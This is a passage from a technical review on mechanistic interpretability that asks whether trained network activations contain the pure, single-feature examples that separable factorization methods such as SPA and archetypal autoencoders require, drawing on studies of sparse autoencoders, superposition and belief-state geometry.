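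The same caution applies to a second test. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and checked how well a single weight could indicate whether an object was present. The archetypal versions were right about 94% to 96% of the time, and TopK 81% to 83%. The improvement is substantial, since always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time with 20 objects. But each activation represented a whole collage, so the archetypal versions detected objects well without a pure example of any object in the training data.

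### The effect of a shared start

The published code initializes B to the identity matrix, so the initial directions are the centroids themselves. K-means produces the same centroids for every run. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) pointed out in *Ablating Archetypes* that two archetypal runs therefore start with identical directions, while the TopK runs used for comparison start with unrelated ones.

To separate the two effects, they also started a TopK autoencoder from the centroids without the archetypal constraint. They ran the experiments on DINOv2 activations for photographs of rabbits and on activations from layer 6 of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The distance in the table is one minus the average cosine similarity after matching, so lower values mean better agreement.

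| Method | Images: distance | Images: variance explained | Language: distance | Language: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, centroid start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| TopK, centroid start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

Adding the constraint to the shared start reduced agreement. It also lowered the variance explained by about three percentage points on images and 16 on language, compared with TopK from the same start.

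In another experiment on the language model, Brzozowski and Chung gave each archetypal run a different random start but kept the same centroids. They measured the average cosine distance from a direction in one run to the nearest direction in the other. This distance fell from 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens, while TopK with random starts reached 0.17. The constrained runs converged, but more slowly than the unconstrained ones. The random start may partly explain this, because an average of thousands of centroids with random weights lies near the centre of the data, a poor place to begin. Brzozowski and Chung also used only one set of training settings, one class of images and one layer of the language model, so the constraint could still help elsewhere. Still, the original comparison does not show that the constraint caused the agreement.

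*Aligned Training* (2026), by the same two researchers, aims to improve stability in a different way, by fixing the inner product between each direction and its corresponding encoder row at one. This improved agreement between runs on Gemma 2 2B, a larger language model, without confining the directions to the data hull.

### Agreement without pure examples

Requiring dictionary vectors to lie in the convex hull of the data can make two runs agree even when training has found no structure. Suppose the average activation has length 10 and every activation lies within a distance of 1 from it. The hull then lies in a ball of radius 1 around the average. Any two points in this ball have a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, so two dictionaries chosen at random from the hull would look almost perfectly stable.

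The effect is weaker in real activations, but still present. Brzozowski and Chung found that the cosine similarity between different centroids averaged 0.30 for images and 0.36 for language, and fell to about zero when they subtracted the mean activation. *Archetypal SAE* reports standardising the data, which would remove the effect, but the public notebook and code library do not standardise or centre the activations. Even so, an average similarity of 0.3 is too low to explain a stability score of 0.93 by itself.

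Fel and colleagues proved that, in the strict form, two runs on the same data X produce matrices of r directions that differ by at most 2√r‖X‖. This bound does not show that the runs find similar directions. No direction in the hull is longer than the longest activation, so any two dictionaries in the hull satisfy the bound.

Disagreement between runs is also hard to interpret. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of the language model GPT-2. On average, a direction from one run had a match in about 75% of the others, counting a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 as a match. Many directions recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none, but the directions in this unstable group spanned much the same subspace each time. In synthetic data with known features confined to a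 few dimensions, the autoencoders also recovered the subspace but not the individual features. Runs can therefore disagree because several bases describe the same structure equally well. Pure columns would remove this ambiguity.

Later work on DINOv2 suggests why pure columns might be missing. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an archetypal autoencoder with 32,000 directions, built from 128,000 centroids. It explained more than 88% of the variance with eight active directions per token, but many directions were far from perpendicular, and some formed nearly opposite pairs. The researchers propose that an activation is a sum of several weighted averages, each over its own group of archetypes. One group might represent the kind of animal, another its position in the image and a third its depth. Attention, which combines information from different tokens, has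 this form because each head computes a weighted average of vectors and the layer adds the results.

As evidence, Fel and colleagues report that archetypal analysis with only ten archetypes per image reconstructs the activations as well as the sparse autoencoder does. This is compatible with the proposal, but each image has its own ten archetypes, so the result does not identify a set that all images share.

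If the proposal is right, a vertex of the data hull is a sum of one archetype from each active group. Three groups of ten archetypes in independent subspaces would produce 1,000 vertices from 30 archetypes. Even without noise, an algorithm that searches for vertices would then find combinations such as "rabbit, on the left, in the foreground" and never "rabbit" alone.

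## What separability would require of neural activations

Suppose the columns of X are activations, the columns of W are feature directions, and H contains the feature strengths. Separability then means that every feature is active alone on at least one input.

Researchers often assume that X = WH + N holds for activations, though not that W and H are separable. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call this the linear representation hypothesis and consider it a useful approximation that holds only in some settings, because some features interact nonlinearly or spread over several subspaces. Here, N includes these departures. The hypothesis also allows negative strengths, but H must be nonnegative, so a feature that can point both ways needs two basis vectors, w and −w. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) fits this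 kind of factorization to language model activations, with signed feature directions and nonnegative strengths, but its fitting method does not search for pure columns.

### Negative entries and unlimited strengths

SPA works even if W has negative entries, but the mixing weights in each column must sum to at most one. Dividing each data column by the sum of its entries ensures this only when the data are nonnegative. The activation (1, −1) can't be scaled this way because its entries sum to zero, and scaling (1, −0.9) would make both the activation and its noise ten times as large. Dividing by length doesn't help either, because every column then has length 1 and pure columns tie with mixtures in SPA's first selection.

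In a satellite image, the weights sum to one because materials share the area of a pixel. Feature strengths have no such limit. If 20 features with perpendicular directions of length 1 are all active at strength 1, the activation has length √20, or about 4.5, while a pure activation of the same strength has length 1. SPA would therefore start with the activations that combine the most features. Many language models rescale activations to a fixed length before a layer uses them, but this limits the sum of the squared strengths rather than the sum of the strengths. If that length is 1, the 20 features would each have strength 0.22 and their strengths would sum to about 4.5, compared with 1 for a pure activation.

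Some layers end in a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Their activations are nonnegative, so dividing each column by its sum works.

### More features than dimensions

Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, because single neurons can respond to unrelated concepts for other reasons. If superposition occurs, r is larger than m, so the columns of W are linearly dependent, σ is zero and SPA's noise bound guarantees nothing.

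*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses 4,096 directions for activations of 768 numbers. SPA could find at most 768 of these directions, fewer than one in five, because it cannot find more directions than the rank of the data. Preconditioning would not help, because a change of coordinates cannot increase the rank.

The factorization can be unique even when the directions are linearly dependent. Suppose W is known, at most s features are active at a time, and any 2s directions are linearly independent. If two different sets of strengths produced the same activation, subtracting one set from the other would give coefficients, not all zero, that combine at most 2s directions to zero, which their independence rules out. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) uses this condition to prove that, in its model of classification, a network's activations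 determine the sparse variables behind them.

Opposite directions violate the condition even for s = 1. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three features, which have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and the strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second and third largely cancel, which leaves the activation (0.5, 0.2). Strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would give the same activation, and the paper's autoencoder returns those instead. It therefore ranks the first feature as the strongest, although the second is twice as strong.

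### When features surround the origin

XRAY and other methods that look for extreme rays do not need W to have full rank, but they need the data cone to have extreme rays. A pair of opposite features can remove some of them. Suppose w stands for the past tense, −w for the future tense and v for French. The average of the mixtures v + w and v − w is v, the pure example of French, so v is no longer an extreme ray.

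With many features, the cone may fill the entire space. Wendel's theorem gives the probability of this for random directions. If r directions come independently from a distribution that is symmetric about the origin, the probability that they do *not* generate the whole m-dimensional space is

P(at most m − 1 heads in r − 1 tosses of a fair coin),

as Hug and Schneider (2021), in *Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones*, write it.

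The coin tosses come from choosing a direction on each of r fixed lines through the origin, with one toss deciding between the two directions on each line. The chosen directions fail to generate the whole space exactly when some vector u has a positive inner product with all of them. The r planes perpendicular to the lines cut the space into regions. Moving u within a region does not change the sign of any inner product, so each region corresponds to exactly one of the 2^r choices. In two dimensions, three lines give six regions and eight choices, so the probability of failure is 6/8. The formula gives the same value, since two tosses produce at most one head with probability 3/4. *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls* (2026) gives a new proof that the number of failing choices is the same for all lines in general position.

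In 768 dimensions, the cone generated by random feature directions abruptly goes from covering part of the space to covering all of it as features are added. The probability that the cone is smaller than the whole space is 99.99% with 1,400 features, exactly one half with 1,536, about 1 in 30,000 with 1,700, and below 10^−370 with 4,096. Removing one of the 4,096 directions barely changes this probability, so the remaining 4,095 can almost certainly reproduce that direction with nonnegative weights. The cone then has no extreme rays, even if every feature has a perfectly pure example.

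If nonnegative combinations of the features fill the whole activation space, an exact fit doesn't identify the features. The 768 coordinate unit vectors together with (−1, −1, …, −1) also generate the whole space, so these 769 directions reproduce every activation exactly. Doing so generally takes hundreds of nonzero weights per activation, which is why sparse autoencoders limit the number of active directions.

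Trained feature directions are not random, which can change the conclusion of the cone argument. Suppose all directions have length 1 and the same positive component along some vector u. They then lie on one side of the origin, and each is an extreme ray, however many there are. To write one direction as a nonnegative combination of others, the weights would have to sum to one to match the component along u, but a weighted average of different points on a sphere lies inside it. Nonnegative activations, such as those after a ReLU, also cannot surround the origin. Wendel's theorem therefore describes what to expect without such structure, and finding out whether a real layer has it requires measurement.

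### What a limit on total strength would restore

If the strengths in each activation summed to at most one, the data would lie in a bounded set, the convex hull of the feature directions and the origin. In the example with tenses, the most extreme permitted mixtures would be (v + w)/2 and (v − w)/2. Their average is only v/2, so v would again be a vertex.

The number of features would then matter much less. Gillis showed when introducing SNPA that the pure columns are identifiable under this limit exactly when every basis vector lies at a positive distance from the convex hull of the others and the origin. For 4,096 random unit vectors in 768 dimensions, the inner product of two vectors rarely exceeds 0.2. Any point in the convex hull of the origin and all but one of the vectors therefore has an inner product of at most about 0.2 with the remaining vector, so it lies at least about 0.8 away.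 At that distance, the guarantee for an exact search for the best r columns would hold for noise of up to 0.1, although the search is infeasible at this size.

The limit is a strong assumption. If 20 features are active together, their strengths must average at most 1/20, where 1 is the strength of each feature's own strongest pure example.

### How often a feature is alone

Even with a favourable geometry, each feature needs pure examples, in which no other feature is active. Suppose features are active independently, and let pj be the probability that feature j is active. Then the fraction of a feature's appearances in which it is alone is the product of (1 − pj) over all other features. Since 1 − p is at most e^(−p), this fraction is at most e^(−k), where k is the average number of other active features. It is close to e^(−k) if every other feature is rare.

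| Other features active on average (k) | Share of appearances alone | Pure examples in 100,000 appearances | Appearances per pure example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37,000 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 670 | 150 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 4.5 | 22,000 |
| 20 | 0.0000002% | 0.0002 | 490 million |

The table counts appearances of the feature rather than inputs, and a feature that is active on one token in a million needs 100 billion tokens to appear 100,000 times. Separability also requires a pure example of every feature. With k = 10, features average 4.5 pure examples each, but about 44 of the 4,096 would have none by chance.

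Extra data helps much more in text analysis, where the pure examples are anchor words. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions and a Provably Efficient Algorithm* (2015) cites a proof that topics drawn from a standard random model are almost certain to be approximately separable if the vocabulary grows fast enough relative to the number of topics. More activations can also be collected, but the number needed grows exponentially with k.

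Near-pure examples, in which every companion has less than a tenth of the main feature's strength, might be enough. If a fraction f of companions is stronger than that, the share of near-pure appearances is e^(−kf), compared with e^(−k) for pure ones. When companion strengths are spread evenly between 0 and the main feature's strength, f is 0.9. The expected number of usable examples in 100,000 appearances then rises from 670 to 1,100 for k = 5, but only from 0.0002 to 0.0015 for k = 20.

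Near-pure examples are more common if most companions are very weak. With k = 20 and f = 0.25, kf is 5, so there are again 670 near-pure examples, each with 15 weak companions on average. If the companions' strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 and their directions are nearly perpendicular, their combined error is about 0.22 times the main feature's length, or an angle of about 13 degrees. SPA's theorem requires far purer examples. Averaging all 670 would reduce the error to about 0.015, because the companions differ between examples, but the analyst would first have to find the examples and group them correctly.

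Cui and colleagues reach a similar limit for sparse autoencoders. They assume independent features and prove full recovery of the feature strengths only as the probability that each feature is present approaches zero. In that limit, almost every activation that contains any feature contains exactly one.

Pure examples are not always necessary. Nelson and colleagues generated 768-dimensional data from 4,096 random directions, with exactly 40 active in each data point, so no data point was pure. Two runs of a standard TopK autoencoder found directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 after matching. For a version that allows negative strengths and computes them in several steps, the similarity was 0.999. They also proved that two autoencoders with low error must nearly agree if, for each feature, the data contain pairs of activations that share only that feature, and certain other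 conditions hold. The pair condition is much easier to satisfy than purity, but it does not lead to a polynomial-time algorithm like those for separable data.

*Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) also does not require pure examples. It gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a nonnegative autoencoder to recover the true factors, based on how widely the strengths vary in combination. The theorem assumes that W has full column rank, which excludes superposition.

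### Features that depend on one another

Real features are not independent, and dependence can change these estimates by many orders of magnitude in either direction. Pure examples are more common if some inputs are much simpler than others. Suppose k is 20 on average, but 1% of a feature's appearances are on simple inputs with only three other active features on average. In 100,000 appearances of the feature, the simple inputs alone would provide about 50 pure examples, compared with 0.0002 if every input were equally complex.

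Dependence between features is harmful when one feature implies another. If a layer has a feature for French and a more general one for any foreign language, the French feature never occurs alone. Let g be the general direction and s the specific one, and suppose each has strength 1 when active. The purest example of French is then g + s. Every combination of the two that occurs in the data lies in the cone generated by g and g + s, so an algorithm for separable data would return these two vectors and reconstruct the data perfectly. If g and s are perpendicular and equally long, the estimate for French is 45 degrees away from s. The estimate improves if the general feature is sometimes weak when the specific one is strong, but not if we only collect more examples of the same kind.

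The direction g + s could also serve as the French feature, and the data alone cannot settle which description is right, because both fit exactly with nonnegative weights. The weaker condition of Nelson and colleagues fails here too, because any two activations that contain the French feature also share the general one. The proof in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) that sparse data determine the features likewise assumes that features rarely occur together.

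Some components may be active on every input. A language model has to track each token's position in the text and which word it is. If the layer represents position and word identity as features, a feature of the wider context, such as the topic, is never active alone. If even one component is active on every input, no other component has a pure example, whatever the value of k.

### Changing the data

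If the permanent component is a constant vector b, subtracting it from every activation solves the problem. The mean activation is an imperfect estimate of b because it also includes the average contribution of all the features. With 4,096 equally common features in random directions, of which 20 are active on average, each at strength 1, that contribution has a length of about 0.31, so subtracting the mean leaves an error of that size in every pure example. Common features cause larger errors. If a feature is active at strength 1 on half of all inputs, subtracting the mean changes its strengths from 0 and 1 to −0.5 and 0.5, so it contaminates every activation. Subtraction also fails if the permanent component varies between inputs, as a component that encodes position would.

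Another option is to restrict the data to a subset of inputs, such as short sentences on one subject, which can lower both k and r. If only 300 features occur in a 768-dimensional layer and their directions are random unit vectors, the directions are almost certainly linearly independent and σ is about 0.37. SPA's theorem then applies again, but only if the noise, including any impurity, is below about 0.00002. Any feature that defines the subset is also active throughout it, so in a collection of French sentences the analyst has to subtract the French component.

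Analysts can also design inputs to isolate a feature. A single word may activate fewer features than a paragraph, but it may also activate features of its own, such as one for the start of a text. A pair of inputs that differ in only one respect is more promising, because subtracting one activation from the other cancels everything they share. If only one feature changes, the difference is a pure column up to sign, even if hundreds of other features are active in both inputs. However, changing one word is likely to change several features. The analyst must also have a particular feature in mind to construct such a pair, whereas algorithms for separable data are meant to find features that nobody has specified.

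## Evidence on near-pure examples in trained networks

No published study appears to run SPA, XRAY or another vertex search directly on a trained network's activations. The evidence is indirect, and most of it comes from sparse autoencoders, which let researchers count the features active on each token, and from experiments in which researchers know what the network should represent.

### How many features are active at once

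L0 is the average number of features an autoencoder uses per token. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) uses a public autoencoder with 16,384 features and an L0 of about 68 for layer 20 of the language model Gemma-2-9B. Nelson and colleagues set L0 to 40 out of 4,096 features for both the language model Pythia-160m and the image model DINOv2. Fel and colleagues chose eight out of 32,000 for DINOv2. L0 therefore depends partly on the choices of whoever trains the autoencoder.

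Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that a sparse autoencoder's L0, the average number of latents active per input, has one correct value and that other values distort the learned features. They generated artificial activations from 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with 11 features active on average. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 learned the true features. With an L0 of 18 it still learned many of them, but with an L0 of 5 every direction it learned was a mixture of features. Yet the autoencoder with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one built from the true features and held to the same L0.

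An autoencoder can lower its reconstruction error by mixing features in one direction. For example, suppose feature a occurs alone half the time and with feature b the other half. Both have strength 1, their directions are perpendicular, and the autoencoder has only one direction to cover both cases. If it uses the direction of a, the mean squared error is 0.5. Tilting that direction 32 degrees towards b lowers the error to 0.19.

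The true features of a language model are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for an indirect sign of mixing. Mixed directions are more similar because they share components. In the artificial data, average similarity was lowest at the correct L0. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, two small language models, similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers restricted to a few features also worked best near that value. For one type of autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, similarity was lowest at an L0 of 250 to 300. Some of the curves are nearly flat over a wide range, so the method is better at ruling out low values than at finding the best one. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, which may be too low.

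These L0 values make exact purity very unlikely. If features were independent, a feature would be alone in roughly one of every 10³⁰ of its appearances at an L0 of 68, and one of every 10⁸⁷ at an L0 of 200. Real features are dependent, so the true shares could be far larger, but they would have to be larger by many orders of magnitude for exactly pure examples to turn up in practice.

How close an activation is to a pure example depends on the strengths of its active features as well as their number. If 68 perpendicular features are equally strong, each carries 1.5% of the activation's squared length, and the activation is 83 degrees away from every one of them. For the activation to be within 10 degrees of its strongest feature, that feature would have to carry 97% of the squared length. Nobody appears to have published figures for the strongest feature's share in language models. Average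 counts also can't be used to tell whether some features are active on every token, as a component for position might be.

### Why purity depends on the dictionary

The strongest feature's measured share would depend on the list of features used. For example, a dictionary that contains every activation as a direction makes every activation pure, while an autoencoder that always uses 40 features for each activation can never represent one as pure, though some of the 40 may be very weak.

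In the earlier example of French and foreign languages, a French sentence has one active feature if the dictionary merges the two features and two if it doesn't. An autoencoder with too low an L0 tends to merge features that occur together. This makes its directions less pure, but activations look purer because the merged features count as one.

Nelson and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders several times from different random starts, matched their directions across runs and compared which ones were active on the same input. The number of directions active in both runs, divided by the number active in at least one, averaged 0.40 for Pythia-160m and 0.52 for DINOv2. With 40 active directions in each run, two runs shared about 23 for Pythia-160m and 27 for DINOv2. A token whose strongest feature dominates in one run may therefore look like a mixture in another.

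Nelson and colleagues proved that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well but disagree about which features are active, so fixing the dictionary would not always determine whether an example is pure. A test of purity is more convincing if the features are defined independently of the dictionary, as they are when researchers design the data themselves.

### Belief states and their corners

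One such design uses a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step. An observer who knows the process but sees only the tokens can work out the probability of each hidden state. These probabilities make up the observer's belief state. They are nonnegative and sum to one, so every belief state is a point in a simplex, and at a corner the observer is certain of the hidden state.

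Belief states are close to the ideal case for separable factorization. Suppose an activation is a constant vector c plus a weighted sum of vectors vk, with the probabilities ηk as weights. Since the probabilities sum to one,

c + Σ ηk vk = Σ ηk (c + vk).

This is the model X = WH with basis vectors wk = c + vk, and the weights automatically satisfy SPA's condition. A pure column is an activation for which the network assigns probability 1 to a single hidden state.

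In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on tokens from hidden Markov processes. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, and its belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. They used linear regression to predict the known belief states from the network's 64-dimensional activations. The predictions reproduced the fractal, even on activations left out of the fit. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the predictions collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

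The regression had the correct belief states as its targets, so it located the corners from labels instead of from extreme activations. In a process like Mess3, the data also never quite reach the corners. In one example, the hidden state stays the same with probability 0.9 and switches to each of the other two with probability 0.05. Each state emits its own token with probability 0.85 and each of the others with probability 0.075. Even if one token repeats forever, the observer's belief in the matching state levels off at 98.9%.

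For three perpendicular basis vectors of length 1, such a point is 0.013 from the corner, four times the noise that SPA's theorem permits. If SPA picked that point anyway, the error would be small. Near-pure examples from belief states can therefore be good enough in practice even when they fall outside the theorem's guarantee.

In the second process, every third token is 0 if the two random bits before it are equal and 1 if they differ. An observer who works out where each group of three begins knows the hidden state exactly, so five of the 36 possible belief states are corners. The data therefore include inputs for which the correct belief is pure. However, Shai and colleagues found the full geometry only when they joined the activations of all the transformer's layers into one vector.

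### Belief states in large language models

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave each of six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. The language models had not been trained on these processes. Late in each sequence, a linear regression at the best layer explained 83% to 99% of the variation in the belief states, depending on the model and the process.

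For Mess3, the next-token probabilities determine the belief state, so a model that represents only those probabilities would pass the test. Two of the other three families of processes provide better evidence, because in both, the activations predicted the belief states better than the next-token probabilities did.

A regression can predict the belief state well even when the belief state does not account for most of the activation, because it can ignore everything irrelevant to the prediction. SPA measures the length of the whole activation, so the irrelevant parts count as noise. Restricting the data to the subspace found by the regression would remove most of this noise, but it would require labels, which an unsupervised method is supposed to do without.

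Balcells and colleagues replaced the activations of the last ten tokens with points computed only from a chosen belief state. When they did this in the last third of the layers, the models' predictions matched the chosen belief about as well as their normal predictions match the original one, so the belief component is enough to drive the next prediction. The experiment does not measure how large the discarded part of the activations was, and they leave unsupervised evidence for the simplex to future work.

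*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses more realistic data. A hidden variable with eight states steers a language model as it generates text, and a second model is trained on the text alone. A linear regression on the second model's activations recovers a noisier version of the ideal observer's belief. After enough tokens in one state, the ideal belief approaches certainty, so the data come close to the corners of the simplex. Here too, the researchers supplied the states and used them to find the simplex.

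In all these experiments, an activation near a corner is pure only with respect to the hidden variable. It may still encode the current token, the position and anything else the layer represents outside the belief subspace.

### Looking for simplices without labels

Levinson searched Gemma-2-9B for simplices without knowing in advance what they might represent. The method has three main steps:

1. Group the autoencoder's directions so that each group lies close to a low-dimensional subspace.
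2. For each token on which a group is active, add up the contributions of that group and discard those of all other features.
3. Fit a simplex to the results with AANet, a neural network version of archetypal analysis.

The grouping starts from directions that pivoted QR selects, using the same picks SPA would make. This is the closest any of these studies comes to applying SPA to a network. But the input to pivoted QR is the learned directions, all scaled to length 1, so the result shows which directions are far apart, not whether any activation is pure.

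Thirteen groups fitted a simplex with three or four corners well enough for further tests. Levinson then checked whether a token's position in the simplex predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than any single feature in the group. If it did not, the simplex might just be several separate features. Five groups passed, either on tokens near the corners or on tokens in the interior.

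| What the corners seem to distinguish | Features in the group | Passed near the corners | Passed in the interior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content words, function words, specialised vocabulary | 26 | yes | yes |
| Simple, formal and complex syntax | 22 | yes | yes |
| Function words, nouns, predicates | 22 | no | yes |
| Grammatical person and complexity | 10 | no | yes |
| Third, first and second person | 6 | yes | no |

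For comparison, Levinson also formed groups at random. Three passed the first screening, and none of these passed the prediction test. This contrast is weaker than it looks. If the five passes were distributed at random among the 16 groups, all five would fall in the 13 real groups 29% of the time. The random groups also contained 17, 47 and 51 features, while the real ones had between 4 and 26, so in the random groups the simplex had to predict better than the best of a larger number of single features. The test also compares a position in a triangle, which consists of two independent numbers, with a single feature, which is one number.

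The group for grammatical person shows that a fitted corner need not be a pure example. About 78% of the tokens near its corners were near the "second person" corner, but a language model asked to recognise this type of text succeeded only 7% of the time. Levinson calls this corner a phantom vertex and suggests that it represents a common default state. Steering the model between the other two corners worked better, succeeding 67% of the time in one direction and 43% in the other.

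AANet places as many corners as the user requests, whether or not any token lies exactly at them. Because its mapping is curved, these corners may not be vertices of the original activations. The second step also removes most of the 68 or so features active on a typical token, so even a token exactly at a corner would be pure only after this removal.

### Several simplices at once

Levinson first tested the method on a small transformer trained on five independent random processes. Each token combined the output of all five, so every activation carried five belief states. Three of the processes have triangular belief geometry. If their contributions add up in independent subspaces, a vertex search would return the 27 combinations of corners instead of individual states, as in the rabbit example. The belief states of the other two processes fill disks, which have no corners, so no finite set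 of pure columns can generate them.

The grouping step separated the five processes without labels, though imperfectly. The matching groups explained 31% to 89% of the variation in the belief states, with an average of 61%. For the three triangular processes, the fit also correctly indicated three corners. Finding the separate subspaces first therefore seems more promising than searching the whole activation for vertices, but the result then depends on the autoencoder again.

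In the sum of convex hulls that Fel and colleagues propose for DINOv2, the hulls can change with the attention pattern, so different images may have different corners. An attention head averages vectors using softmax weights, which are always positive, so its output can approach a corner of its hull but never reach it exactly unless the vectors coincide. Fel and colleagues infer the corners from the way attention works and from the fit of the archetypes, and no one has shown that they correspond to pure tokens.

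### Factorizing activations directly

Researchers applied NMF to image networks before language models. Many image networks use ReLU, so their activations are nonnegative and ordinary NMF works without adjustment. The resulting factors often correspond to recognisable parts of objects. This shows that the additive model can be useful, but ordinary NMF does not require any image or patch to contain only one part.

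In their survey, Barez and colleagues consider classical NMF unsuitable in general for neural activations, because activations can have negative entries and removing these may distort the data. This is a good reason not to use standard NMF programs, but SPA accepts negative entries. They also mention separability but give no evidence on whether activations satisfy it.

Semi-nonnegative factorization avoids the problem by requiring only H to be nonnegative. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, by Shafran, Geiger and Geva, applies it to neuron activations from the MLP layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. An MLP layer processes each token separately, so each column of the data matrix lists the neuron activations for one token. The method fits 100 to 400 basis vectors by updating W and H in turn, and keeps only the largest entries of each basis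 vector so that each vector involves few neurons.

To test the basis vectors, Shafran and colleagues had a language model describe the texts on which each one was most active, then write five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. In most layers, more than 75% of the vectors matched the fitting sentences better than the neutral ones. The vectors did about as well as public sparse autoencoders on this test and were better at steering the model towards the described concept.

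The study does not report how many columns of H are dominated by a single weight, which would have been a rough measure of purity. An MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons, so a model with 100 basis vectors is far below SPA's rank limit. Separability could therefore be tested directly by running SPA on the same matrix and comparing its reconstruction error and basis vectors with those of the existing factorization. A very poor match would count against separability at that number of features, though a good match would not prove it.

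The study's results for the days of the week suggest a case where purity would fail. The basis vectors for the seven days share a core of neurons, and each day also has neurons of its own. When Shafran and colleagues amplified the shared neurons in GPT-2 Large, the scores of all seven day names rose by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to Monday raised the score of "Monday" by 2.0 and lowered the other six. If the shared core is always active when a day is mentioned, an algorithm for separable data would return "day of the week" plus "Monday", as in the example with French.

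### Where pure examples are most likely

Early layers are one possible source of near-pure examples. In Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-2, the basis vectors found by Shafran and colleagues matched their descriptions especially well in the first layer. Shafran and colleagues suggest that attention has mixed in less information from other tokens at that point, so the activations contain fewer entangled concepts. They did not test this explanation, and a layer that mostly represents individual words might also score well because words are easy to describe.

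Token embeddings, the vectors that represent words before the first layer, contain no information from the surrounding text. Whether they are pure depends on what counts as a feature. If every word is its own feature, each embedding is a pure column by definition. But if words share features, an embedding can be a mixture even without context. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of "Canada", which may combine features for countries, North America, nouns and words that start with C.

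Narrow tasks are more promising because they can limit how many things a network has to represent. The hidden Markov experiments are the clearest case, since they have few hidden states and it is known which inputs lead to near-certainty about the state. These results do not carry over directly to ordinary text. Shai and colleagues expect the belief simplex for natural language to have more dimensions than the activations, so a network would have to compress it, and SPA's rank limit would then prevent it from finding all the corners.

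Small networks with enough neurons may have a different kind of purity. Zhou and Klindt study networks that classify inputs generated from nonnegative hidden variables. They prove that each neuron represents one variable if there are exactly as many neurons as variables, activations are nonnegative and training favours small activations. In their simulations, networks with a ReLU output slowly approached this solution, while those with a linear output continued to mix the variables. In the terms used here, a network with this solution has pure rows but need not have pure columns, because several neurons can be active on every input. Its neurons already are the features, so SPA has no further features to find.

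The linear model may fail when a network has fewer neurons than variables that matter for its task. Zhou and Klindt prove that the best network is generally nonlinear in this case if the variables can vary freely over some region instead of being sparse. In simulations with eight variables, nonlinear networks outperformed linear ones when they had two to six neurons, but not when they had eight. A pure example would not solve the problem under these conditions, because activations would no longer be sums of fixed feature directions.
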